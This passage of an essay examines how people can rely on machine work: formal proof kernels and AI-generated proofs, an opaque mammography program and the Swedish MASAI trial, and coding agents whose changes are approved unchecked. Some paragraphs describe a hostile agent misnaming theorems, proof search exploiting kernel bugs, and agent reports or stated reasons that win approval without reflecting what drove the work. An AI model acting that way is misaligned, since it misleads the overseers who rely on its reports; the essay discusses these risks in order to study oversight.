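Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long hand calculations also depend on empirical beliefs, for example that the person copied the figures correctly. Hume had made much the same point about merchants' sums.

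In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge extended the default entitlement to believe testimony to computers. A mathematician on page ten of a proof relies on her memory of what she proved on page two, but the reliability of her memory isn't one of her premises, and relying on it doesn't make her theorem a finding about her brain. Burge argued that people can rely in the same way on another mind, or on a computer whose output they understand, as long as they have no reason for doubt.

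This may be a good answer to the question of whether mathematics has become empirical. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a particular program worked, because programmers often make mistakes, which seems to be a constant reason for doubt. But a serious error that Ulrich Schmidt found in 1981 was in the part of the proof that people had worked out by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it.

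### Steps that a machine can check

A computer can check reasoning, not just calculations, if somebody writes the reasoning out in enough detail. The mathematician puts the theorem and its proof into a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning, and breaks the proof into steps so small that each one applies a listed rule. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, might start from the following definitions and rules. S means "the number after", so 1 is S0, 2 is S1, 3 is S2 and 4 is S3. Addition has two rules: n + 0 = n, and n + Sm = S(n + m).

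1. 2 + 2 = 2 + S1, by the definition of 2
2. 2 + S1 = S(2 + 1), by the second rule
3. S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S0), by the definition of 1
4. S(2 + S0) = S(S(2 + 0)), by the second rule
5. S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S2), by the first rule
6. S(S2) = S3 = 4, by the definitions of 3 and 4

A program called the kernel checks such a proof and accepts it only if every step applies a rule correctly. The kernel can be short because it only checks proofs and doesn't have to find them. In HOL Light, one of the older systems, it has fewer than 500 lines of code. The software that helps people write the proofs is much larger and may contain many mistakes, but these do little harm because the kernel should reject any faulty proof that results.

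In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem that covered both the part done by hand and the part done by computer. Anyone who accepts it still relies on a machine, as Tymoczko could point out, but they rely on a small program that many people have used for other proofs, rather than one written for a single theorem.

### Hales and the oranges

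In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that nobody can pack equal spheres more tightly than a greengrocer stacks oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, after working on it with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who worked on it for about four years. They reported that they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the paper in 2005.

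Nobody has counted how often referees who feel 99% certain turn out to be right, so the figure is hard to interpret. Hales was not satisfied with it. In 2003 he had started a project to write a complete formal proof, which he thought might take twenty years. He and 21 collaborators finished it in 2014. In 2010, he and some of them published a list of errors in the original proof. Checking one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Two systems checked different parts of the formal proof, so people had to make sure that a statement in one meant the same as its translation in the other.

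Anyone who doubts the result today needs to read only the formal statement about spheres and the definitions it uses, not the 300 pages, and to satisfy themselves that the checking software works.

### Why checking is easier than finding

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk about the number 2⁶⁷ − 1. According to a story told by Eric Temple Bell, Cole calculated the number on the blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same answer and sat down without having said a word. Finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but his audience could check them in a few minutes without trusting him or knowing how he had found them.

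Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. If ten moves are possible at each step, there are 10²⁰ ways to write twenty steps, but the kernel needs to check only the twenty steps it is given. Mathematicians don't search blindly, but they may still take years to find the right steps. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

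When checking is this much easier, the author's honesty and methods no longer matter. Schön could draw a convincing graph without doing the experiment, but no one can fake a valid proof. A babysitter's motives matter because the parents will want to leave her alone with the children again, whereas a theorem stays true whoever proved it. The maintainers of one library on Reservoir, an index of projects in the formal language Lean, apply this reasoning to software agents that contribute proofs. They think even a hostile agent can't corrupt the library, because the kernel re-checks everything. Such an agent could still fill the library with true theorems under misleading names.

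### What is left to trust

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to decide whether it is the right statement. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) makes this point about conjectures with famous names. Suppose someone wants to prove that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, but carelessly defines "prime" to include 1. The kernel will accept 7 = 5 + 1 + 1 as a sum of three primes, and it may accept a proof of a weaker claim than the intended one.

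Such mistakes are easy to make when definitions depend on other definitions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but the work was full of errors. Later efforts went better. In September the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its software agents had written in 11 days. Experts accepted the proof. By 10 November the theorem about three primes also had a formal proof. Harald Helfgott had claimed to prove that theorem in 2013, in an argument that grew to more than 500 pages.

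Kernels have faults too. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the system Gonthier used. An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on such a bug and prove something false, but a program that tries millions of candidate proofs and keeps whatever the kernel accepts might well do so, even if nobody meant to cheat. So the author's methods matter a little if the checker has a bug.

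The remedy is a second kernel written by other people, for the same reason that the bookkeeper needed a clerk in another room. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, though there was no public record yet of a full review by mathematicians.

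The kernel also depends on a compiler, which turns its code into instructions for the machine, and on the machine itself. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that reading a program's source code isn't enough to be sure what the compiled program does. Processor faults are less of a worry, because people can repeat the check on different hardware. And nobody can show that the rules of logic are sound without using much the same rules, which is the circularity Alston described.

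### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Quanta Magazine reported that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. By late November about 42% of the main results had them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

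OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs might have problems. Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The company also revised fourteen others, some to repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable. Infobae reports that he also expects errors in some, possibly serious ones, and worries about the proofs that nobody has put into Lean.

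Ordinary refereeing becomes less reliable when many manuscripts contain plausible but wrong proofs. Suppose, for illustration, that a model produces 400 correct proofs and 2,000 convincing but wrong ones. Referees who accept every correct proof and catch 95% of the wrong ones would still let 100 wrong ones through, a fifth of everything they accept, whereas a sound kernel would let none through, however many were submitted.

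One of the results with a formal proof was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he and his colleagues were "pretty sure" of it because of the Lean proof, although it appeared that no human had understood the argument yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. Tymoczko's Martians were in much the same position with Simon, but they had no kernel to check his proofs.

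On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof about how fast a computer can multiply matrices, together with a formal proof of part of it. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that the argument used an unannounced intermediate result about how hard it is to tell whether a list contains a duplicate. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* says researchers had been stuck on that question since the early 1970s. If correct, the intermediate result would be important in its own right, but the formal proof doesn't fully cover it, so specialists will have to reconstruct the argument before anyone can rely on it.

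### When the formal proof and the paper differ

A formal proof may also be correct when the written proof it is supposed to translate is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked one of OpenAI's chatbots to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, is true, but the proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. The chatbot replied with a correct proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the translation might have thought that the original was sound.

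They found similar mismatches in a proof OpenAI announced in September, about whether the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down. At one point the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs five and so proves less. Elsewhere the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code is no evidence that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

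So mathematicians may have good reason to believe the theorem and still need to referee the paper before using any of its intermediate results. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, but their result concerns the worst possible texts and doesn't show how often translation goes wrong in ordinary ones.

People can disagree about what a formal statement means. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics. This is part of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess the work said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, which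 runs to about a million lines, matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which they had not released. Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes existence only in a weak sense, which the official description of the problem rules out unless the solver also proves further properties. Both sides could agree that every line of the code is valid, so settling the matter requires someone to compare the code with the official description rather than run the kernel again.

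A kernel also cannot confirm how OpenAI obtained its results. The company said that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. Readers can accept a formally proved theorem without trusting the company, but they have little besides its word for claims about the model.

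### Why few tasks are like proofs

A completed sudoku or a school timetable without clashes can be hard to produce but easy to check. Most work that people entrust to others isn't like this. A homeowner, for example, can't list everything she wants from the neighbour who waters her plants. But a mathematician who poses a problem can say exactly what would count as a solution, even with no idea how to find one.

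A proof is also finished when the author hands it over, and all of it can be inspected. By contrast, weapons can be kept somewhere other than the site being inspected, and a surgeon's work may look perfect for a year before it fails. But an engineer who proves that a bridge will carry a given load if its steel has a certain strength still needs somebody to test the steel, because the proof can't show that the supplier delivered steel that strong.

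Mathematicians also want to know whether a result is new and important, and why it is true, none of which a kernel can check. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the OpenAI texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. A formal proof would have given him a reason to believe the theorems, but he would still have had to read the papers to learn anything else from them.

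## The mammography program: relying on a machine whose reasoning cannot be followed

Some radiologists use a computer program to help read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women for breast cancer. One widely studied program scores each examination from 1 to 10 and marks areas that look suspicious. The clinic can switch the program off and the radiologist can disagree with any score, so they have a good deal of control. But if a woman's scan gets a 9, neither can find out how the program arrived at that score, whereas a mathematician who doubts a formal proof can check it line by line.

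### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009, called a process epistemically opaque to people who do not know every part of it that bears on whether its result is justified. He called it essentially opaque if the limits of human minds mean they could never know all those parts. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), analyse the idea in terms of access and surveyability. A manufacturer that keeps its code secret denies people access to the steps, though a regulator could restore that access. Even with full access, people may be unable to survey the steps because there are too many to take in.

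Mammography programs are usually neural networks. They compute a score from the brightness of each point in an image through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, using numbers that the software adjusted during training on earlier scans. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, point out that nobody could stop such a network at a given moment and give a full account of its state. A second computer could repeat the arithmetic and find no errors, but this wouldn't show that the score was right. A formal proof establishes its theorem if every step is correct, but a neural network can do every multiplication correctly and still give a score of 2 to the scan of a woman who has cancer.

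Some engineers try to address this with a second program that explains the first one's results. Durán and Pozzi describe one that reports how much each piece of information about a person influenced a prediction. In its designers' example, a system classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and very few people with such gains have low incomes. The report showed that his marital status and education mattered far more than his country of origin. That would help anyone who suspected discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the man's income was low.

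The explaining program may also be wrong or biased. Asking for a third program to explain it is like asking for someone to audit O'Neill's auditors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) adds that different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same result. A persuasive explanation may also make doctors trust a program more without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

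### Relying on a record

Durán and Formanek accept the opacity and look for another justification for trusting the results. They start from process reliabilism, a theory associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can know by looking that it is raining, even if they don't know how eyes work. Computational reliabilism applies this theory to computers. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extended it to medicine and argued that opaque programs pose less of a problem for medical knowledge than many scholars believe.

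A good record is only part of the evidence that a program is reliable. Durán and Pozzi list three kinds of indicator: technical testing, the scientific knowledge that went into the program and its data, and scrutiny by other scientists and regulators. As an example of scrutiny, they describe a system that suggested the drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. The researchers could debate this without following the system's reasoning. The indicators are largely independent of one another, so their agreement is stronger evidence, as it was with the bookkeeper and the clerk.

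Durán and Pozzi also raise difficulties for the view. Researchers rarely have every relevant indicator, so they may give too much weight to the few they have. And suppose a generally reliable program classifies a patient with cancer as healthy. On this view the program is still reliable, but it is not obvious that her doctor may go on relying on it as before. A single miss seems a poor reason to stop, since every screening method misses some cancers. But the miss may be the first sign of a pattern, and a doctor who can't follow the program's reasoning can't tell from that one result whether it is.

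A good record may also fail to justify acting on a result. Durán and Pozzi discuss a program that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, reportedly with 95% accuracy. A judge who sent someone to prison because of the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights, whatever the program's record. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma discuss the related worry that computational reliabilism may be necessary for trust but not sufficient. The problem is less acute for a mammography program, because a bad score normally leads to a closer look rather than straight to treatment.

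### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence about a mammography program comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard there. In the other group, the program's score determined how many radiologists read each scan. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The radiologists also saw the areas the program had marked. According to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, the program's makers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations.

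An early analysis of about 80,000 women found more cancers in the group with the program, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the full trial the difference was clearer, and radiologists did 44% less reading in the group with the program. The researchers then had to wait for the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues reported them in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

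| | With the program | Two radiologists without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to show that using the program did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with the program, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, which only just excludes the 20% limit. So the trial gives good evidence that the new arrangement is not much worse in this respect, but doesn't establish that it is better. Lund University, which ran the trial, made a stronger claim in the title of its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening: Fewer missed cancer cases*.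 An expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

The higher sensitivity is also harder to interpret than it looks. Screening with the program found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Finding a harmless cancer raises the sensitivity figure just as much as finding a dangerous one. The European panel thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but small cancers are also more likely than larger ones to need no treatment. As Sánchez points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths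 from breast cancer.

Even so, MASAI is close to what computational reliabilism requires. Doctors confirmed the results through further tests and two years of diagnoses, neither of which depended on the program's scores, so this was more like dipping a stick in Roxanne's petrol tank than reading her gauge again. Nobody needed to know why any scan got its score. But the trial tested the program together with Swedish radiologists, who read every scan, so it can't justify using the program without them.

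### What an average leaves out

If a clinic screens 100,000 women with the program and matches the trial's results, it will find 640 cancers, miss 155, and recall about 1,490 women who don't have cancer. A woman the clinic recalls therefore has about a 30% chance of having cancer, and a woman it clears has about a 1 in 630 chance of being diagnosed before her next screening.

These figures also show why reliability needs a careful definition. Durán and Pozzi call an algorithm reliable if it gives scientifically valuable results more often than not. The clinic's screening would be correct for 98.4% of the women, but a program that told every woman she was healthy would be correct for 99.2% and would find no cancers. So a clinic needs to know which mistakes a program makes as well as how many.

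The one-in-630 figure is an average over thousands of women who differ from any particular patient in ways that may matter. If a second radiologist had cleared the patient, the first radiologist could ask why, and might learn that her colleague had taken a shadow for an old scar when the woman had never had surgery. She can't question the program this way, so the best she can do is look for results from women more like her patient. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity held across ages and levels of breast density, though not for cancers that had yet to invade the surrounding tissue. But researchers can't divide even a very large trial into groups so fine that everyone in them is alike. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem. A reliabilist has to say which process must be reliable, and "this program on Swedish women" and "this program on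 women with implants" may not be equally reliable.

An average can also hide a group for whom the program works badly. Suppose that screening finds only 40% of one kind of cancer, which makes up 5% of the cancers in a trial. If it finds 82.6% of the rest, its overall sensitivity is still 80.5%. In a clinic where half the cancers are of the difficult kind, sensitivity would fall to about 61%. Nobody has shown that the MASAI program has such a weakness, but the trial tested one program in one country. Sánchez searched Spanish and Portuguese databases as well as English ones and found no Latin American study that met the review's criteria.

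Sánchez describes another program, which American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds had installed it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors who used it routinely hadn't noticed, because they saw alerts one patient at a time and couldn't judge its performance across a hospital.

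Programs also change. MASAI used version 1.7 of its program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version is probably better, but a clinic that installs it is not using exactly the program that the trial tested. If manufacturers update their software every year or two, the results of trials that follow women for two years will often be for versions that clinics have already replaced.

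### Whether a program can be trusted

Joshua Hatherley and Mark Ryan both argued in 2020 that people can rely on a program but cannot trust it. Hatherley, whom Durán and Pozzi quote, separates reliance from trust much as Dormandy separated forecasts from demands. A program has no goodwill and can't make a commitment, so on most accounts of trust between people it is the wrong kind of thing to trust. Ryan considers a less demanding account, in which trusting something means calculating that it will probably perform as expected, but he thinks this describes only reliance. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase. Joanna Bryson warns that companies may use talk of trustworthy machines to shift the blame for failures from themselves to their software.

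*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) defines trust in a way that doesn't require the trusted thing to have motives. On this account, a person has simple trust in something if they are willing to rely on it without gathering further information about whether it will do the job. They have reflective trust if they believe it is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that give people good reason to rely on it in this way. The fullest kind of trust combines the willingness with the belief. A radiologist who is too busy to check a program she knows little about has only simple trust, while one who is convinced that the program is excellent but can't stop checking it has only reflective trust. Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude also allows for trust in machines.

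Durán and Pozzi object that people rely on many things without monitoring them, so it is unclear why a radiologist who stops checking has gone beyond reliance. This seems right, since someone who has owned an alarm clock for years doesn't test it every night but still only relies on it. Ferrario and colleagues identify an important difference in how people rely on things, but their definition of trust leaves out the right to complain, which was Baier's reason for distinguishing trust from reliance.

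Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that a machine's obligations can come from its function, much as a heart ought to pump blood. On this view, a mammography program that reliably finds cancers would be trustworthy even though it has no motives. But a heart that stops has not wronged anyone, so this "ought" is much weaker than the one that applies to a doctor. A machine can also perform its function well and still harm people. Sánchez describes a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted what patients would cost, as its designers intended. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, the program selected too few Black patients. In a simulation that used illness instead of cost, Black patients' share of those chosen rose from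 17.7% to 46.5%.

Philip Nickel's proposal looks more promising. On his view, a doctor who relies on a program gives it some of her discretion and expects it to work as it should, but its makers are obliged to see that it does. An international panel of experts adopted part of this idea in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, which defines trust in medical AI as giving a system discretionary power over a particular task. Durán and Pozzi reply that trust of this kind may just be trust in the makers, who can't always foresee what a program that learns will do. Even if they are right, the proposal may lose little, because a woman whose cancer the program missed can't sensibly resent the software but may well have a complaint against a company that hid poor test results or a clinic that never asked for any.

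Ferrario has since revised his account. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) treats trust as a measurable property of reliance instead of a separate attitude. The less people monitor something they rely on, and the more they expect to gain from it, the more they trust it. Ferrario imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses a program to read X-rays. Bob accepts and rejects its results as accurately as his colleagues do, but he spends far longer reading the documentation and asking for second opinions, so on Ferrario's account he trusts the program less than they do.

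Researchers could test this account by measuring how much time doctors spend checking. But the account implies that all reliance involves some trust, so it would count Kant's neighbours as trusting him when they set their clocks by his walks. Ferrario accepts that some philosophers will reject the account for such reasons. He mainly wants to know whether people rely on a program when it is right and for good reasons, and he thinks the word "trust" may matter less with machines than people had supposed.

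The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI call for human oversight, which seems odd if a trustworthy system is one that people have good reason to rely on without checking. Ferrario replies that Bob's hospital may make him carry out certain checks whatever he thinks of the program, and his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident in it. This resembles the babysitting agency that requires a camera in every house. A hospital can also do the checking itself, by comparing a year's results with later diagnoses, while its radiologists rely on the program from day to day. But many people understand oversight to mean that a doctor approves each result and can overrule it, which is only useful if the doctor can tell when the program is wrong.

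### Overruling without insight

A doctor usually can't confirm a program's result when she has to act on it. As Ferrario observes, if she already knew the right answer, she wouldn't need the program. Suppose a program is right about 900 of 1,000 difficult scans. A radiologist reviews them all and rejects 60 of the 100 wrong results, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. She has corrected 60 errors and introduced 90, so she would have made fewer errors by never overruling the program.

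The radiologist helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, and this gets harder as the program improves. If the program is right about 980 of 1,000 scans and she still catches 60% of its errors, she corrects 12 and can reject only about 1.2% of the correct results before she introduces as many errors as she corrects. Missing a cancer is usually much worse than recalling a healthy woman, so it may be sensible to overrule a low score more readily than a high one. In the comparison of program versions, both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the scans of women who later had interval cancers, although the radiologists had cleared these women at the time. But many healthy women also get the top score, so a radiologist can't tell from the score alone when she would be wrong to dismiss it.

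Experiments suggest that doctors often fail to overrule a program when they should. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 20% of the time, compared with about 80% when it was right. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Real programs make far fewer mistakes, and no patient's health was at stake in the experiment, so the figures can't be applied directly to clinics.

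A missing warning can mislead as well. In a small British study, ten readers found a median of 71% of the cancers a program had missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they used it. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, 44 doctors had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

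Opacity is probably not the whole explanation. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from a machine or a human expert. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on written cases, and those who couldn't scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little from it, but some may have disregarded its advice when it was right.

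Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more with mammograms because a radiologist can check a marked area quickly by looking at it, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits the cases of the stranger and the clerk. The power to overrule the program is most useful to someone with evidence it lacks, such as a radiologist who knows that the patient has felt a lump or has a scar from an earlier operation. The radiologist could also write down her own reading before she sees the program's score, so that she can learn from any disagreement.

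### Skill after the program

The clinic's power to switch the program off also depends on having doctors who can work without it. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that doctors lose some of this ability. It looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Programs that highlight possible growths on the screen can help considerably. Sánchez reports a randomized trial in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with such a program and 40.4% without one.

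Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors performed without the program after they had got used to it. At four Polish centres, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

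Losing skill is one explanation, but the study can't rule out others. Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so the patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier, or have paid less attention on days when they knew the program was off. Three months is too short to show whether the change lasts. The confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so even if the program caused it, the effect could be small. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that measured this effect directly.

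If the effect is real, a clinic that has relied on a program for several years may still be able to switch it off, but at greater risk than before. Trials like MASAI wouldn't detect this, because they compare doctors who have the program with doctors who don't, and don't measure how well doctors perform after losing it. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well their doctors perform unaided. For mammography, the tests could use old scans whose outcomes are already known, so that no patient would have to go without the program.

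## Software agents that work unsupervised: approving work one has not checked

AI agents are language models connected to tools, so they can edit files and run commands for hours without help. They carry out whole tasks, whereas a mammography program gives a score and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make her company's login page faster. An hour later it has changed 600 lines in fourteen files, and she sees a summary and a button to approve the changes.

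She has a great deal of control, since she can reject the changes and could have stopped the agent halfway, but neither helps her tell whether the changes are right. If a tenth of such changes contain a serious fault and she rejects one in twenty at random, a tenth of what she approves will still be faulty. To stop an agent in time, she would also have to notice that something is wrong. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), the computer scientist Jérémie Lumbroso notes that several coding agents ask a person to allow or refuse a command, although the person has no realistic way to assess its consequences in the time available.

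She can confirm some things herself by logging in, timing the page and running the tests, but for much of the rest she has only the agent's summary. If the agent wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code, in which case they will pass even though the code is wrong. Unlike a mathematician with a formal proof, she also rarely has an exact statement of everything the software must do.

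### Words that secure approval

Lumbroso distinguishes two uses of language in delegating work. Cybernetic language (from the Greek for "helmsman") steers action, as in "Pass the salt," and succeeds when the world comes to match the words. Epistemic language conveys understanding, and succeeds when the words match the world and the hearer can check that they do. Lumbroso cites Anscombe, who draws a similar contrast between a shopping list and a detective's notes.

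An agent can legitimately use a report to explain its work or to get approval for it, but a report that sounds like an explanation can serve only to get approval. Suppose two people have changed the same lines of code and the agent reports that it resolved the conflict by keeping the newer version. The programmer can't tell from that sentence whether it is a true account or just a phrase that tends to end the conversation. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the system that someone had removed, she can check whether that is true.

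Lumbroso grades reasons by how much checking they allow. A reason is legible if another person can read it, contestable if it comes with a statement of what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the agent actually does. The grade also depends on the reader. When Lumbroso had agents build a phone app in a programming language he didn't know, he could verify that each screen did what he had asked. He could read and question their reasons for how they organised the code, but someone else would have had to verify them.

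### What would have changed the decision

He proposes that every consequential choice in delegated work should be recorded with the condition that would have changed it. His record has five parts. The table simplifies his example, an invented decision about how a phone app keeps its users logged in.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | A: short-lived digital passes that the app keeps renewing. B: long-lived passes. C: a central check on every request |
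| Recommendation | A |
| Rationale | A suits phone apps and C does not; a thief could do more harm with a long-lived pass |
| Confidence | Medium to high, since the team has not yet built the safeguard against stolen passes |
| Falsifier | Choose C if security reviewers insist that cancelling someone's access must take effect at once, or if a website replaces the app |

A programmer who knows little about digital passes may still know what the security reviewers insist on. The last entry therefore shows her where her own knowledge could change the result, as a patient's history does for a radiologist.

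An entry that should give a reason to reverse a decision is easy to fill in badly. When Lumbroso audited ten such entries from real projects, all ten instead described what reversing the decision would take, which doesn't help anyone notice a mistake, even if they know it would waste a week.

An agent may also give a plausible condition that had nothing to do with its choice. Researchers have found that the reasoning a language model writes out can omit what drove its answer. Lumbroso therefore wants to test records against behaviour. A reader who has seen only the record predicts what the agent would choose if the reviewers did insist on immediate cancellation, or if the app merely changed colour. Someone then gives the same model the original instructions afresh, once unchanged and once with the change, withholding the record both times. If the model switches to C for the reviewers and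 keeps A for the new colour, the record has predicted its choices correctly. If it keeps A in both cases, the stated condition may have had no bearing on the original choice, though the model may also have been right to ignore it.

This test is attractive because a model can be given the same case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first run, which is impossible with a human judge. But a successful prediction shows only that the record describes how the model chooses, so a model that always picked A for a bad reason, and recorded that reason, would also pass.

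Lumbroso acknowledges that nobody has run the test yet. He presents his own projects as illustrations, not controlled evidence, and concedes that a skilled user might have got the same results from a capable model without any of this. In one case that is open to inspection, a draft record for a public tool he maintains recommended switching one option off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off since 2022, so Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation. The stated reason made the error easy to find, but a careful collaborator might have checked the code anyway.

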